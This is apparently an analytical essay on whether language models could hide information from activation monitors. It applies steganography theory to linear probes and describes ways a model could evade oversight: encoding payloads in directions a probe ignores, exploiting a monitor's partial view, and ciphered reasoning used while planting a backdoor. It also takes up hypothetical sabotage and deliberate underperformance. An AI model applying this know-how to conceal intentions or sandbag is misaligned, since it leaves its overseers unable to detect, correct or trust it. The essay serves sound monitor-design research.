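# How much a language model could hide from activation monitors, and what the limits of steganography say about monitor design

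## Background: activations, monitors and hidden messages

An activation monitor reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and flags signs of anything the monitor's designers want to catch, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in innocent-looking data so that an inspector has no reason to suspect it is there. Researchers have studied steganography mathematically since the 1980s, and much of their work concerns how much a sender can hide before a good inspector will notice. An activation monitor is also an inspector, so the same mathematics can help to work out what might get past it.

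### How a transformer turns text into activations

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, a neural network that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model on the Llama 3 design with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The open model OLMo-2-7B has the same number of layers and the same list length, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

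Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the lists of earlier tokens into the list of the current one, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" refers to. A small neural network, the MLP, then works on each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list: each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. Its content at any point is a plain sum:

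residual stream after layer k = embedding + everything that layers 1 to k have added

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token is likely to come next. An activation is the 4,096 numbers at one layer for one token. A 32-layer model produces 32 activations, or about 131,000 numbers, for each token, and about 131 million numbers for a thousand-token answer.

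An early layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A monitor attached halfway up can therefore pick up much of what the lower layers computed, but nothing that the upper layers will add. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single position in the list need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It makes more sense to look for information in directions, which are weighted combinations of the 4,096 numbers, as the simplest monitors do.

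### Linear probes and their errors

A linear probe computes a score from one activation:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products". For example, with three entries instead of 4,096, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, 0.2, −1) and b = 0.1 give a score of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability, here about 0.65.

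The weights come from labelled examples. The designers collect texts, label each one innocent or guilty, run them all through the language model and save the activations at a chosen layer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then adjusts w and b until guilty examples tend to score high and innocent ones low. It minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, which penalises confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. The language model does not change. The training set can be very small. The probe in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses 200 examples and takes the raw residual stream as its input.

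Labels are harder to get for deception, because nobody can look up what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on statements that contradict something established earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool the model had just used. They labelled 163,016 transcripts this way.

An answer contains many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) averages the layer 20 activations over all the tokens of a response except the last five. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) scores each token and then averages the scores. Averaging before or after scoring gives the same result when the score is a weighted sum, but the order matters for nonlinear probes, which replace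 the weighted sum with a small neural network.

The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold chosen by its designers. Suppose a probe gives four honest answers the scores −2.1, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, and four deceptive answers the scores −0.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags one honest answer (a false alarm rate of 25%) and misses one deceptive answer (a miss rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 1.3 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses two deceptive answers, or 50%.

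The usual summary of a monitor's performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the deceptive answer scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

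Operators cannot tell from a high AUROC how a monitor will perform at the threshold they choose. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested a probe for harmful answers that had an AUROC of 0.982. They set its threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1% on one dataset, but the rate was 3.9% on another. At that rate, a million harmless answers would produce 39,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

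### Why read activations as well as text

An alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the transcript, but Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and Google now runs such probes in its public Gemini models. *Undercurrent* (2026) points out that a probe can also act sooner, since the signal may be present while the model is still processing its input, before it has written any problematic text. Text monitors are still somewhat more accurate in the matched comparison by Guan and colleagues, but they depend on the text revealing the problem. Many of the strongest ones rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider that fragile, because developers have several times accidentally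 put pressure on the written reasoning during training.

Sometimes the text alone cannot show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had it, so only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a small transformer probe, more complex than a linear one, distinguished the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. Activations can therefore contain evidence that the text lacks. The older study of hidden messages is more useful for asking whether a model could hide that evidence from a monitor.

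### The prisoners' problem

Steganography aims to conceal that a message exists. Encryption only makes the message unreadable, and sometimes being seen to send an encrypted message is enough to get the sender into trouble. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the scientific study of steganography to a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters to each other pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds any sign of a secret message. They therefore have to hide their plans in letters that look ordinary.

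Simmons had in mind a real case that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report information such as the number of missiles, but not their locations. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send forbidden data alongside the permitted signal.

The cover is the innocent data, here an ordinary letter. The payload is the hidden information, measured in bits. Alice and Bob share a secret key that lets them place and read the payload. As in cryptography, the standard assumption is that Willie knows the method but not the key.

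Alice might, for example, open each letter with either "Dear Bob" or "My dear Bob" to encode a 0 or a 1. The key is a list of random bits. Where the key has a 1, Alice flips the message bit before she picks the greeting, and Bob flips it back. Even if Willie knows about the greeting trick, the greetings look random to him without the key. Random greetings could still make him suspicious if Alice used to choose them differently.

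### How far a warden can get

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned that last point into a definition. Willie faces a statistical test: did this letter come from the distribution of innocent covers, P_c, or from the distribution of letters with a payload, P_s? Cachin measures the security of a scheme by the KL divergence (also known as relative entropy) between them:

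D(P_c‖P_s) = Σ P_c(x) · ln( P_c(x) / P_s(x) )

The sum runs over every possible letter x. Each term compares the letter's probability with and without a payload, and weights the comparison by the probability without one. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that before the plot, Alice wrote "Dear Bob" 60% of the time and "My dear Bob" 40% of the time. When she hides a payload, she uses each greeting half the time. Then D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

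To see what 0.02 means for Willie, one needs a link between D and his error rates. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, set it out for covert radio, where the warden listens for a faint transmission in noise. For the best possible detector, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 − V, where V is the total variation distance: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. V is awkward to compute for long sequences of observations, but Pinsker's inequality guarantees that it is at most √(D/2). It follows that, for any detector whatsoever,

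false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

A warden who ignores the letters and accuses at random has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that sum to 1. Flagging 30% of all letters at random, for example, gives a 30% false alarm rate and a 70% miss rate. With D = 0.02, √(D/2) is 0.1, so the sum cannot fall below 0.9, and even an ideal warden does only slightly better than guessing. In the greetings example, Willie's best test on a single letter is to flag "My dear Bob", which flags 40% of innocent letters and misses 50% of letters with a payload, for a sum of 0.9.

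The same bound caps the AUROC. If the two error rates always add up to at least 0.9, the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by at most 0.1 at any threshold, so the area under the curve is at most 0.595. Cachin's results imply that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner does even worse, missing at least 98% of the letters that carry a payload when D = 0.02.

D in this formula must be in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Cachin's paper uses bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The guarantee weakens quickly as D grows. At D = 0.5 the error rates must add up to at least 0.5, and from D = 2 upwards the formula sets no limit on the detector. Pinsker's inequality is loose for many pairs of distributions, as *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (2025) notes, so the best detector may do worse than the formula allows.

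A large D only means that the inequality does not rule out a good detector. It does not imply that anyone has built one, or that it would be a linear probe. Cachin shows that processing the data can never increase D. A probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, so D between the scores of innocent and guilty cases can be no larger than D between their activations, and it may be much smaller.

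Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure when D = 0, meaning that the two distributions are identical and no test beats guessing. Alice can achieve this if she knows that she normally writes "Dear Bob" 60% of the time, because she can aim for that figure. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, describe the general method, which is to run the scrambled message backwards through a data compressor designed for the covers. This produces greetings in the usual 60–40 proportion, and Bob compresses them to recover the message. Alice can still send up to 0.97 bits per letter, against 1 bit with the detectable scheme, so in this case perfect security barely reduces how much she can send. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* proves that every perfectly secure scheme comes from a coupling, which here is a way of pairing random messages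 with covers that leaves the covers' ordinary frequencies unchanged.

All of this assumes that Alice knows exactly what innocent letters look like. Cachin warns about this assumption. If the covers were random bits, an encrypted message would pass as one of them and D would be zero, but no warden would let prisoners exchange strings of random bits. Barni and colleagues write that nobody knows the statistics of photographs and sound recordings perfectly, so every practical scheme that uses them as covers has a D above zero. The traces then build up from one image to the next, and the payload that Alice can safely send grows only with the square root of the number of images, which is known as the square root law.

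## State who is hiding what, and from whom

The limits from steganography apply to a language model only if parts of the model can stand in for Alice, Bob, the letter and the key. Most have a reasonable counterpart, but the key is hard to match because the monitor's owner usually holds everything that could serve as one.

### Senders and receivers inside a model

Suppose a model is working as a coding agent. At token 50 it reads something that determines whether it will sabotage the program, and at token 900 it writes the line where the sabotage would go. The layers that process token 50 add this decision to the residual stream. At token 900, attention copies the decision forward, and the line of code that the later layers produce depends on it.

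Here the layers at token 50 are Alice, the layers at token 900 are Bob, and the activations are the letters. Willie is the monitor and its designers. The payload is behaviour-relevant information, the part of the model's internal state that changes what it does later. The cover is the activations the model has when it hides nothing.

Alice can also be a lower layer and Bob a higher one on the same token. A monitor at layer 20 will miss a message that layer 5 writes, layer 10 reads and layer 15 erases.

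The model need not intend to hide anything. Training may produce a way of storing the result that a particular monitor cannot read, which gives the monitor's designers much the same problem as deliberate hiding would.

### The model makes its own cover

In ordinary steganography, the cover exists before the message is added, as when Alice changes some of the pixels in a photograph. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) points out that in covert radio, Alice chooses her signal first and the channel then adds the noise that serves as cover. A language model computes the innocent part of an activation and any payload in the same pass, so there is no clean original to compare the activation with.

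A model generates its own covers, which could help it as the sender, since perfect security depends on knowing exactly how the covers are distributed. But a model can generate covers without knowing their distribution, just as people speak without knowing how often they use each word. According to *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010), the square root law applies when the detector knows the distribution and the sender does not.

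Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes a way round this for a sender with unlimited access to covers, who draws covers until one happens to contain the right message. The method takes a lot of work and can carry only a very small payload, and a model can't redraw because it computes each activation just once. Training seems a more plausible route, since it adjusts the weights over very many examples and could gradually remove whatever traces a monitor penalises.

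The sender may have another advantage, because a residual stream is never silent. A covert radio risks detection when it breaks silence. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work on "stealth", in which the transmitter also sends random noise when it has no message. The two parties then need no additional key and lose no speed, although that work assumed an eavesdropper with a noisier view than the receiver's. If some of the variation in a residual stream makes no difference to the output, a payload could replace it.

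To train a monitor to act as the warden, its designers also need covers, which here are examples of activations without a payload. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this requirement is circular for a model's written reasoning, because nobody can collect benign examples without already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. The same problem applies to activations. If a model stores a secret in every transcript, the designers have no innocent transcripts from it, and a probe trained on its transcripts would treat the secret as normal.

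### The warden can see what the receiver sees

Later layers read the residual stream, and the model's owner can copy the same numbers. Wang and colleagues prove their results for this kind of situation, where the adversary observes exactly what the intended receiver does. They note that hiding is then impossible without a secret key.

*Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) defines success as Bob reliably working out both whether Alice is sending and what she sent. If he can do this without a key, Willie can apply the same procedure to the same signal and detect Alice just as reliably.

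One can make the same point about a model without mentioning keys. Suppose that a certain internal state leads the model to sabotage its task 99% of the time, and that without this state it does so 1% of the time. A warden could copy the activations, run the remaining layers in a sandbox and check for sabotage. That test has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 1%. Error rates that add up to 0.02 are possible only if the KL divergence D between the activations with and without that state is at least 2 × 0.98², or about 1.92 nats. So a payload that reliably changes behaviour leaves a large statistical difference in the activations, however it is encoded, provided the warden reads everything the receiver reads.

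Running the remaining layers establishes that a detector exists, but it is a poor monitor. It gives little warning, and it shows what the model writes but not whether the model represents it as false.

### How long a key has to be

A key gives Bob an advantage because he knows where to look. In his presentation, Ker considers a cover of n random bits, or pixels, in which Alice uses m locations for her payload. If she can choose any m locations in any order, she and Bob must share a key of about m × log₂(n) bits to agree on the choice. For a 1,000-bit payload in a million pixels, the key is about 20,000 bits, or 20 times as long as the payload.

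They could use a shorter key by agreeing on a shorter list of possible sets of locations. A key of k bits picks one set out of 2^k. Ker showed in 2009 that, in this model, k must grow at least in proportion to m, or a sufficiently good detector will find the payload.

To see why, suppose Willie tries every set on the list and counts the ones in each. An ordinary pixel is 1 half the time, and a pixel with payload is 1 with probability 0.7. With 1,000 payload locations, the right set contains about 200 more ones than expected from ordinary pixels. Some wrong sets also contain extra ones by chance, and the largest such excess grows roughly as √(m × k) as Willie tries more sets. With a 20-bit key there are about a million sets and the largest chance excess is around 83, so the right set stands out. With a 200-bit key it is around 260, so Willie can't tell the right set from the wrong ones.

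Willie needs unlimited time for this. He could easily check a million sets, but nobody can check 2^200, so a key that is too short in theory may still protect Alice from any warden with a real computer.

Whether the key must grow in proportion to the payload also depends on the mathematical model. Ker followed the 2009 paper, *The Square Root Law requires a linear key*, with *The Square Root Law does not require a linear key* in 2010. Results for covert radio vary too. Bloch's scheme needs a key of roughly √n bits to send roughly √n covert bits over n channel uses, so the key is again proportional to the payload. For Gaussian noise, *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) gives a key that grows more slowly than √n, so it can become a tiny fraction of the message's length.

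### The owner holds the weights

A language model's weights act as the key, because they determine where in the activations the later layers read and how they use the information there. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight contains 128 billion bits, which would be a very long key against a warden who did not have the weights.

A monitor's owner normally has the model's weights, and there is no obvious place for a secret key outside them. A standard transformer draws no random numbers while it computes its activations. Randomness enters only when the software picks each token, and those tokens appear in the transcript. Someone with the weights and the full text can therefore recompute every activation, apart from small rounding differences.

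The owner of a model is therefore in a stronger position than Willie, who knows the method but not the key. If the owner could make full use of the weights, the model could not secretly pass a payload from its earlier layers to its later ones. It can hide one only if the owner lacks the computation, data or understanding to find it.

Computation is the most familiar of the three. Anyone who holds the weights can easily run the model, but finding which input would trigger a certain behaviour can be very hard. Similarly, someone who steals a website's properly hashed password file can check any guess but cannot read off the passwords. A payload that matters only when some rare input arrives could escape a warden who never tries that input.

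A more ordinary limit on the warden is a shortage of data. The model uses the same weights for every transcript, as if Alice and Bob never changed their key, so a warden with enough labelled examples can learn part of that key. Training a probe can be seen as doing this, since logistic regression recovers a direction that the later layers may use. Without labelled examples of the payload, the warden cannot learn the key this way. Poor knowledge of the cover also helps the sender, although Ker still finds a parallel to the square root law when the detector's knowledge of the cover source is incomplete.

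Understanding is harder to define and is probably what owners lack most at present. An owner can look at all 4,096 numbers and every weight that multiplies them without knowing that a particular combination stands for "this statement is false".

### Where this argument is weak

Treating a model's weights as a key is an inference from these theorems, none of which is about neural networks. Disputes about key length do little to weaken that inference, because the owner holds all the weights, however many the payload needs. Stretching a short key does not help the model either. *Key-Efficient Steganography* offers unconditional security for messages no longer than the key and uses a pseudorandom generator for longer ones. *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2015) extends its scheme in the same way. Such a generator turns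 a short random key into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power, but an owner who has identified the generator and its starting key in the weights can run it too.

The assumption of a shared view is much less likely to hold. Bloch shows that Alice and Bob need no key if Bob's channel is better than Willie's, in a sense that he makes precise. Real monitors often have the worse channel. A probe that averages the activations at layer 20 over a whole response discards the order of the tokens and everything at the other layers, while the model's own later layers can still use both. Hiding from such a probe may require no key and no computational trick. Designers can partly fix this by saving more of the activations, which takes more storage and processing.

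The argument also assumes that Bob is inside the model. An accomplice outside could read a message in the model's published text using a key that appears nowhere in the weights. The owner could then study the model's encoding step and still be unable to decode the message, although the step itself might look suspicious.

The owner has one advantage in being able to alter activations as well as read them. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) studies a warden who adds noise to a steganographic channel with no secret key. The number of errors needed to disrupt the channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length, so spreading a message over a larger cover makes it more fragile. An owner who cannot find a payload might still be able to disrupt it with noise that does not damage the model's ordinary work too much.

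### Information that a particular reader can use

If concealment depends on the warden's limits, the definition of "hidden" has to include those limits. KL divergence leaves them out because it describes the best possible detector. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a more suitable measure, called V-information or usable information, which Anwar and colleagues restate and extend.

V stands for a family of readers, such as all linear probes. Y is the fact the reader wants to predict, X is what the reader has anyway, such as the text of the transcript, and Z is the extra signal, here an activation. Each reader assigns a probability to every possible value of Y and incurs a loss of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach. Then

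I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

Usable information is how much the activation reduces the lowest loss that any reader in the family can achieve. The family must include readers that ignore Z, so usable information is never negative.

Suppose a model intends to sabotage half of its tasks and the text gives no clue which ones. The best forecast from the text alone is 50%, with a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss is about 0.47 bits, so linear probes can use about 0.53 bits of information from the activation. A small neural network that could read the intention perfectly from the same activation would get the full 1 bit, including the 0.47 bits hidden from linear probes.

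Anwar and colleagues note that encrypting a text may remove none of its information about a label, yet make the label much harder to predict for any reader with limited computing power. Decrypting the text makes that information usable again, so processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase D. A more elaborate monitor may therefore succeed on activations from which a linear probe extracts nothing.

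### The steganographic gap

Something can be hard for a monitor to read simply because it is hard to read. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare two readers: a receiver that knows the code, and a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not. They also replace the logarithmic loss with any measure of success, such as accuracy. If I_rec is the receiver's improvement from seeing the signal and I_sen is the sentinel's, then

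steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

A normalised gap of 0 means that the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally, and a gap of 1 means that only the receiver benefits. The gap is negative when the sentinel benefits more.

They tested the measure on written reasoning, not activations, and created the hidden messages themselves because present models are not very good at steganography. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a model to track a series of coin flips. One reasoned in ordinary language. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the third version was the receiver and the ordinary version was the sentinel. It fell to 0.29 when the Sun-and-Moon version was the sentinel. In that case, the reasoning raised the receiver's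 accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37. The gap was about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model.

A warden's ability has to be measured, because counting the codewords it lacks would not have predicted these results. The Sun-and-Moon version lacked two of the third version's codewords, and the ordinary version lacked the two in the Sun-and-Moon code, but the gap in the second case was 0.70.

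Another test used Rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The sentinel saw the receiver's reasoning with a growing share of its words in cipher. When the sentinel was as capable as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A smaller sentinel produced negative gaps when little of the text was in cipher, because it needed the reasoning more than the receiver did. The gap also depended on the task. When the numbers in the reasoning were left readable, the gap stayed close to zero for predicting the answer but rose sharply for spotting remarks about being under evaluation.

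Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. Both readers had to recover the secret input that activated the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. One suggested explanation is that models related to the receiver can partly decode its cipher. This may be a reason to build monitors from the model they watch.

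An encoding can also carry information that any capable reader could use. In a loan task, the team trained a model to summarise applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model.

Applying the measure to activations would mean treating the rest of the model as the receiver and a class of probes as the sentinel. Owners can test what the receiver gets from an activation by saving it, inserting it into another run and seeing what changes. This test misses payloads whose effects appear only after it ends. A model that deliberately underperforms would make the gap between receiver and sentinel look too small, and a badly trained probe would make it look too large.

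A positive gap should also be common in honest models, because the later layers can do far more than a probe. Anwar and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish deliberate hiding from a weak sentinel. They suggest trying sentinels of different strengths. A gap that persists against the strong ones is better evidence of steganography.

### Hidden from one probe, from a class, or from everyone

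People who say that a model can hide something from a monitor may mean any of the following claims, which need very different evidence.

| The payload is hidden from | What this means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe | The scores of this probe are nearly the same with and without the payload | Run the probe on cases where the payload is known |
| Every probe of a class | Even the best probe of that kind gets almost no usable information | Train new probes on labelled examples of the payload |
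| Any detector | D between activations with and without the payload is close to zero | Prove it, since no number of failed probes is enough |

If a model evades a deployed probe, that is evidence only that it can hide from that probe. Training a new probe of the same kind may restore detection. If new probes also fail, the payload may be hidden from every probe of that kind, but the designers may also have used too few examples or chosen the wrong layer. For linear probes, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether any such probe could detect the payload.

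The claim that a model could hide a payload from any detector is the least plausible one for payloads that affect what the model does. In the sabotage example, D was at least 1.92 because the two states were distinguishable in the later layers. A model could hide a payload from any detector if the monitor sees only part of the activations, or if the payload has no effect on what the model does. Most of the practical uncertainty is about whether a model could hide a payload from the classes of probes that are feasible to train and run.

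### A running case

In this example, a model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token, so a monitor that reads one layer across a 1,000-token transcript receives 4,096,000 numbers. The model has one of two payloads.

The first is a one-bit intention, whether to sabotage the program at token 900. The model decides at token 50 and can repeat the bit in the activations of every token in between. The warden tries to recover the bit itself, and guessing is right half the time if both answers are equally likely.

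The other is a 32-bit secret, such as an access code that the model read in its prompt and has to use at the end without writing it down earlier. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong. Spread over the whole layer, the secret is one bit for every 128,000 numbers. The warden may not need to read the code, since evidence that the model is carrying one could be enough to raise an alarm.

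The intention is 32 times smaller than the secret, but its size doesn't make it less important to catch. Anwar and colleagues point out that a single bit can produce a large steganographic gap if a decision depends on it, and that a long message may produce almost none if nobody acts on it.

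## Estimate how much information activations have room for

Estimates of how much information a single activation can hold run from a few thousand bits to 65,536, depending on what one counts. The sabotage decision in the running case takes one bit and the access code takes 32, so either would fit many times over. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) stress in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* that the amount a model could hide before a monitor raised an alarm depends on the detector as much as on the channel, so none of these estimates measures that amount.

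### Raw storage

An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, which is enough for 2,048 copies of the access code. Over a 1,000-token transcript, the activations from one layer take up about 65.5 million bits, and those from all 32 layers take up about 2.1 billion.

No encoding can store more than 65,536 bits in those numbers. The model could reach that limit only if it could produce every possible pattern of bits and the reader could detect a change in the last binary digit of any number.

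Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, convert raw storage into a maximum length of text:

number of tokens ≤ (numbers in the vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits, and 65,536 bits can encode about 3,860 tokens.

The same arithmetic gives a much lower limit early in a transcript. A transformer computes its activations from the text so far, so an activation can't contain more information than that text does. The weights also contribute knowledge, but they are the same in every transcript, so they don't raise the limit. At token 50, where the model in the running case makes its decision, the activation can contain at most 50 × 17 = 850 bits.

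### More directions than dimensions

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, so a model that gave each concept its own perpendicular direction could represent at most that many concepts. Superposition is the use of directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and there are far more of those.

To see how many, build a direction by flipping a coin for each of its d entries, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The overlap of two such directions is their dot product, which is an average of d random +1s and −1s. It is typically about 1/√d, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, puts the chance of an overlap larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below 1 as long as

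N < e^(dε²/4)

A set of that size with no bad pairs must then exist. For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions if the largest overlap is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2.

These directions overlap slightly, so they interfere with each other. Suppose the model switches on m of them at strength 1, and a later layer checks a different one by taking a dot product. The result should be 0, but the m small overlaps only partly cancel, which leaves an error of about √(m/d). With 40 directions on, the error is about 0.1, and treating anything above 0.5 as "on" is almost never wrong. With 100 on, the error is about 0.16, and around 19 of the 28,000 directions will appear to be on when they are off. With 1,000 on, the error is about 0.5 and the readings are close to useless.

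Superposition lets a model represent more things, provided that few of them come up at once, but it doesn't increase the number of bits. Choosing which 40 of 28,000 directions to switch on conveys about 430 bits, whereas 4,096 perpendicular directions, each either on or off, convey 4,096 bits.

This makes the warden's search harder, because designers can't complete it by labeling 4,096 directions one by one. A probe aimed at other directions also won't pick up much of a payload by accident. Bell (2026) proves in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* that a random direction has, on average, a share k/d of its squared length inside any fixed set of k dimensions. A monitor that watches 128 of 4,096 dimensions would therefore catch, on average, about 3% of the squared length of a payload in a random direction. This is only a baseline, because a trained model's directions are not random.

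### Packing a text into one vector

Geometry doesn't show how much a real model can read out of a vector. Kuratov and colleagues tested this by placing one extra vector before a text, where the model normally receives a token's embedding. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a separate vector for each text until the model predicted that text as well as possible. They then looked for the longest texts on which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

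Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of prose from old books, Llama-3.2-1B up to 512, and Pythia-160M up to 80. The maximum lengths were the same for fan fiction published after the models' release, so the models were not simply relying on books memorized from their training data.

The text could be that long partly because English is predictable. With random words, the maximum for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. This figure was nearly the same for both kinds of text, at 4,866 bits for the books and 4,541 for random words. Both are about 7% of the raw storage of a vector of that size with 16-bit entries.

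*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter test. The original test used teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. Without teacher forcing, the model has to build on its own output, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it. For Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that scored about 99% with teacher forcing reproduced only 0.4% of the text without it, because the remaining errors were nearly always in the first two tokens.

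The new method starts with a single token. Once the model reproduces it perfectly, the method adds the next token and continues the search from the vector it has found. It stops when it can no longer reach 100% accuracy within a fixed amount of computation. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380 across texts, and the vectors removed 4,391 bits of uncertainty. The average rose to 1,697 tokens when the search used only 256 dimensions. The search method evidently accounted for part of the earlier limit, so these results are lower bounds on how much a vector can hold.

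Dividing 4,391 bits by 1,438 tokens gives a rough figure for English of about 3 bits per token. A 1,000-token transcript in similar prose therefore contains about 3,000 bits, less than a twentieth of one activation's raw storage.

### Dense meaning or brittle steering

Tarasov and colleagues doubt that these vectors store a text in any form the model can use for other purposes. In some middle layers, the extra vector drew 20–60% of the model's attention. They added a vector to questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the original passage was still in the prompt. When they stopped the first several layers from attending to the vector, accuracy recovered and the model could no longer reproduce the text. They call the mechanism "brittle steering".

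This finding concerns the form of the information more than its amount. The same frozen model reproduces a different text exactly for each vector, so the vectors must contain enough information to tell those texts apart. A hidden payload would also have to steer the model. But a payload that took over the model's attention and damaged its other work would probably be easy to notice, so the 4,391 bits are a poor guide to how much a model could carry while behaving normally.

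An even larger obstacle is that an optimiser found these vectors by repeated trial, one text at a time. A model computes each activation once, and its later layers need a code that also works for new payloads. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Tarasov and colleagues fitted a single set of 256 dimensions to 50 texts together, and the model reproduced an average of 742 tokens per text. When they kept those dimensions fixed and tried 50 new texts, the average dropped to 8.7 tokens, or 36 bits, which is barely enough for the access code. Training might produce a better shared code, since it could change the weights that write and read it, which these experiments did not change.

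How much can be recovered from a vector also depends on how many layers read it. The team cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. One layer could recover 97 tokens from a vector, and four layers could recover 400. A payload written at layer 28 of a 32-layer model leaves only four layers to read it, so there may be less usable room in later layers, although shortened models are an indirect test of this.

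### Different prompts give different activations

A model's activations retain what it has read by default. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer's mapping from prompts to last-token activations is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts produce different activations.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and the proof shows that this probability stays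 zero after training with gradient descent, the usual method.

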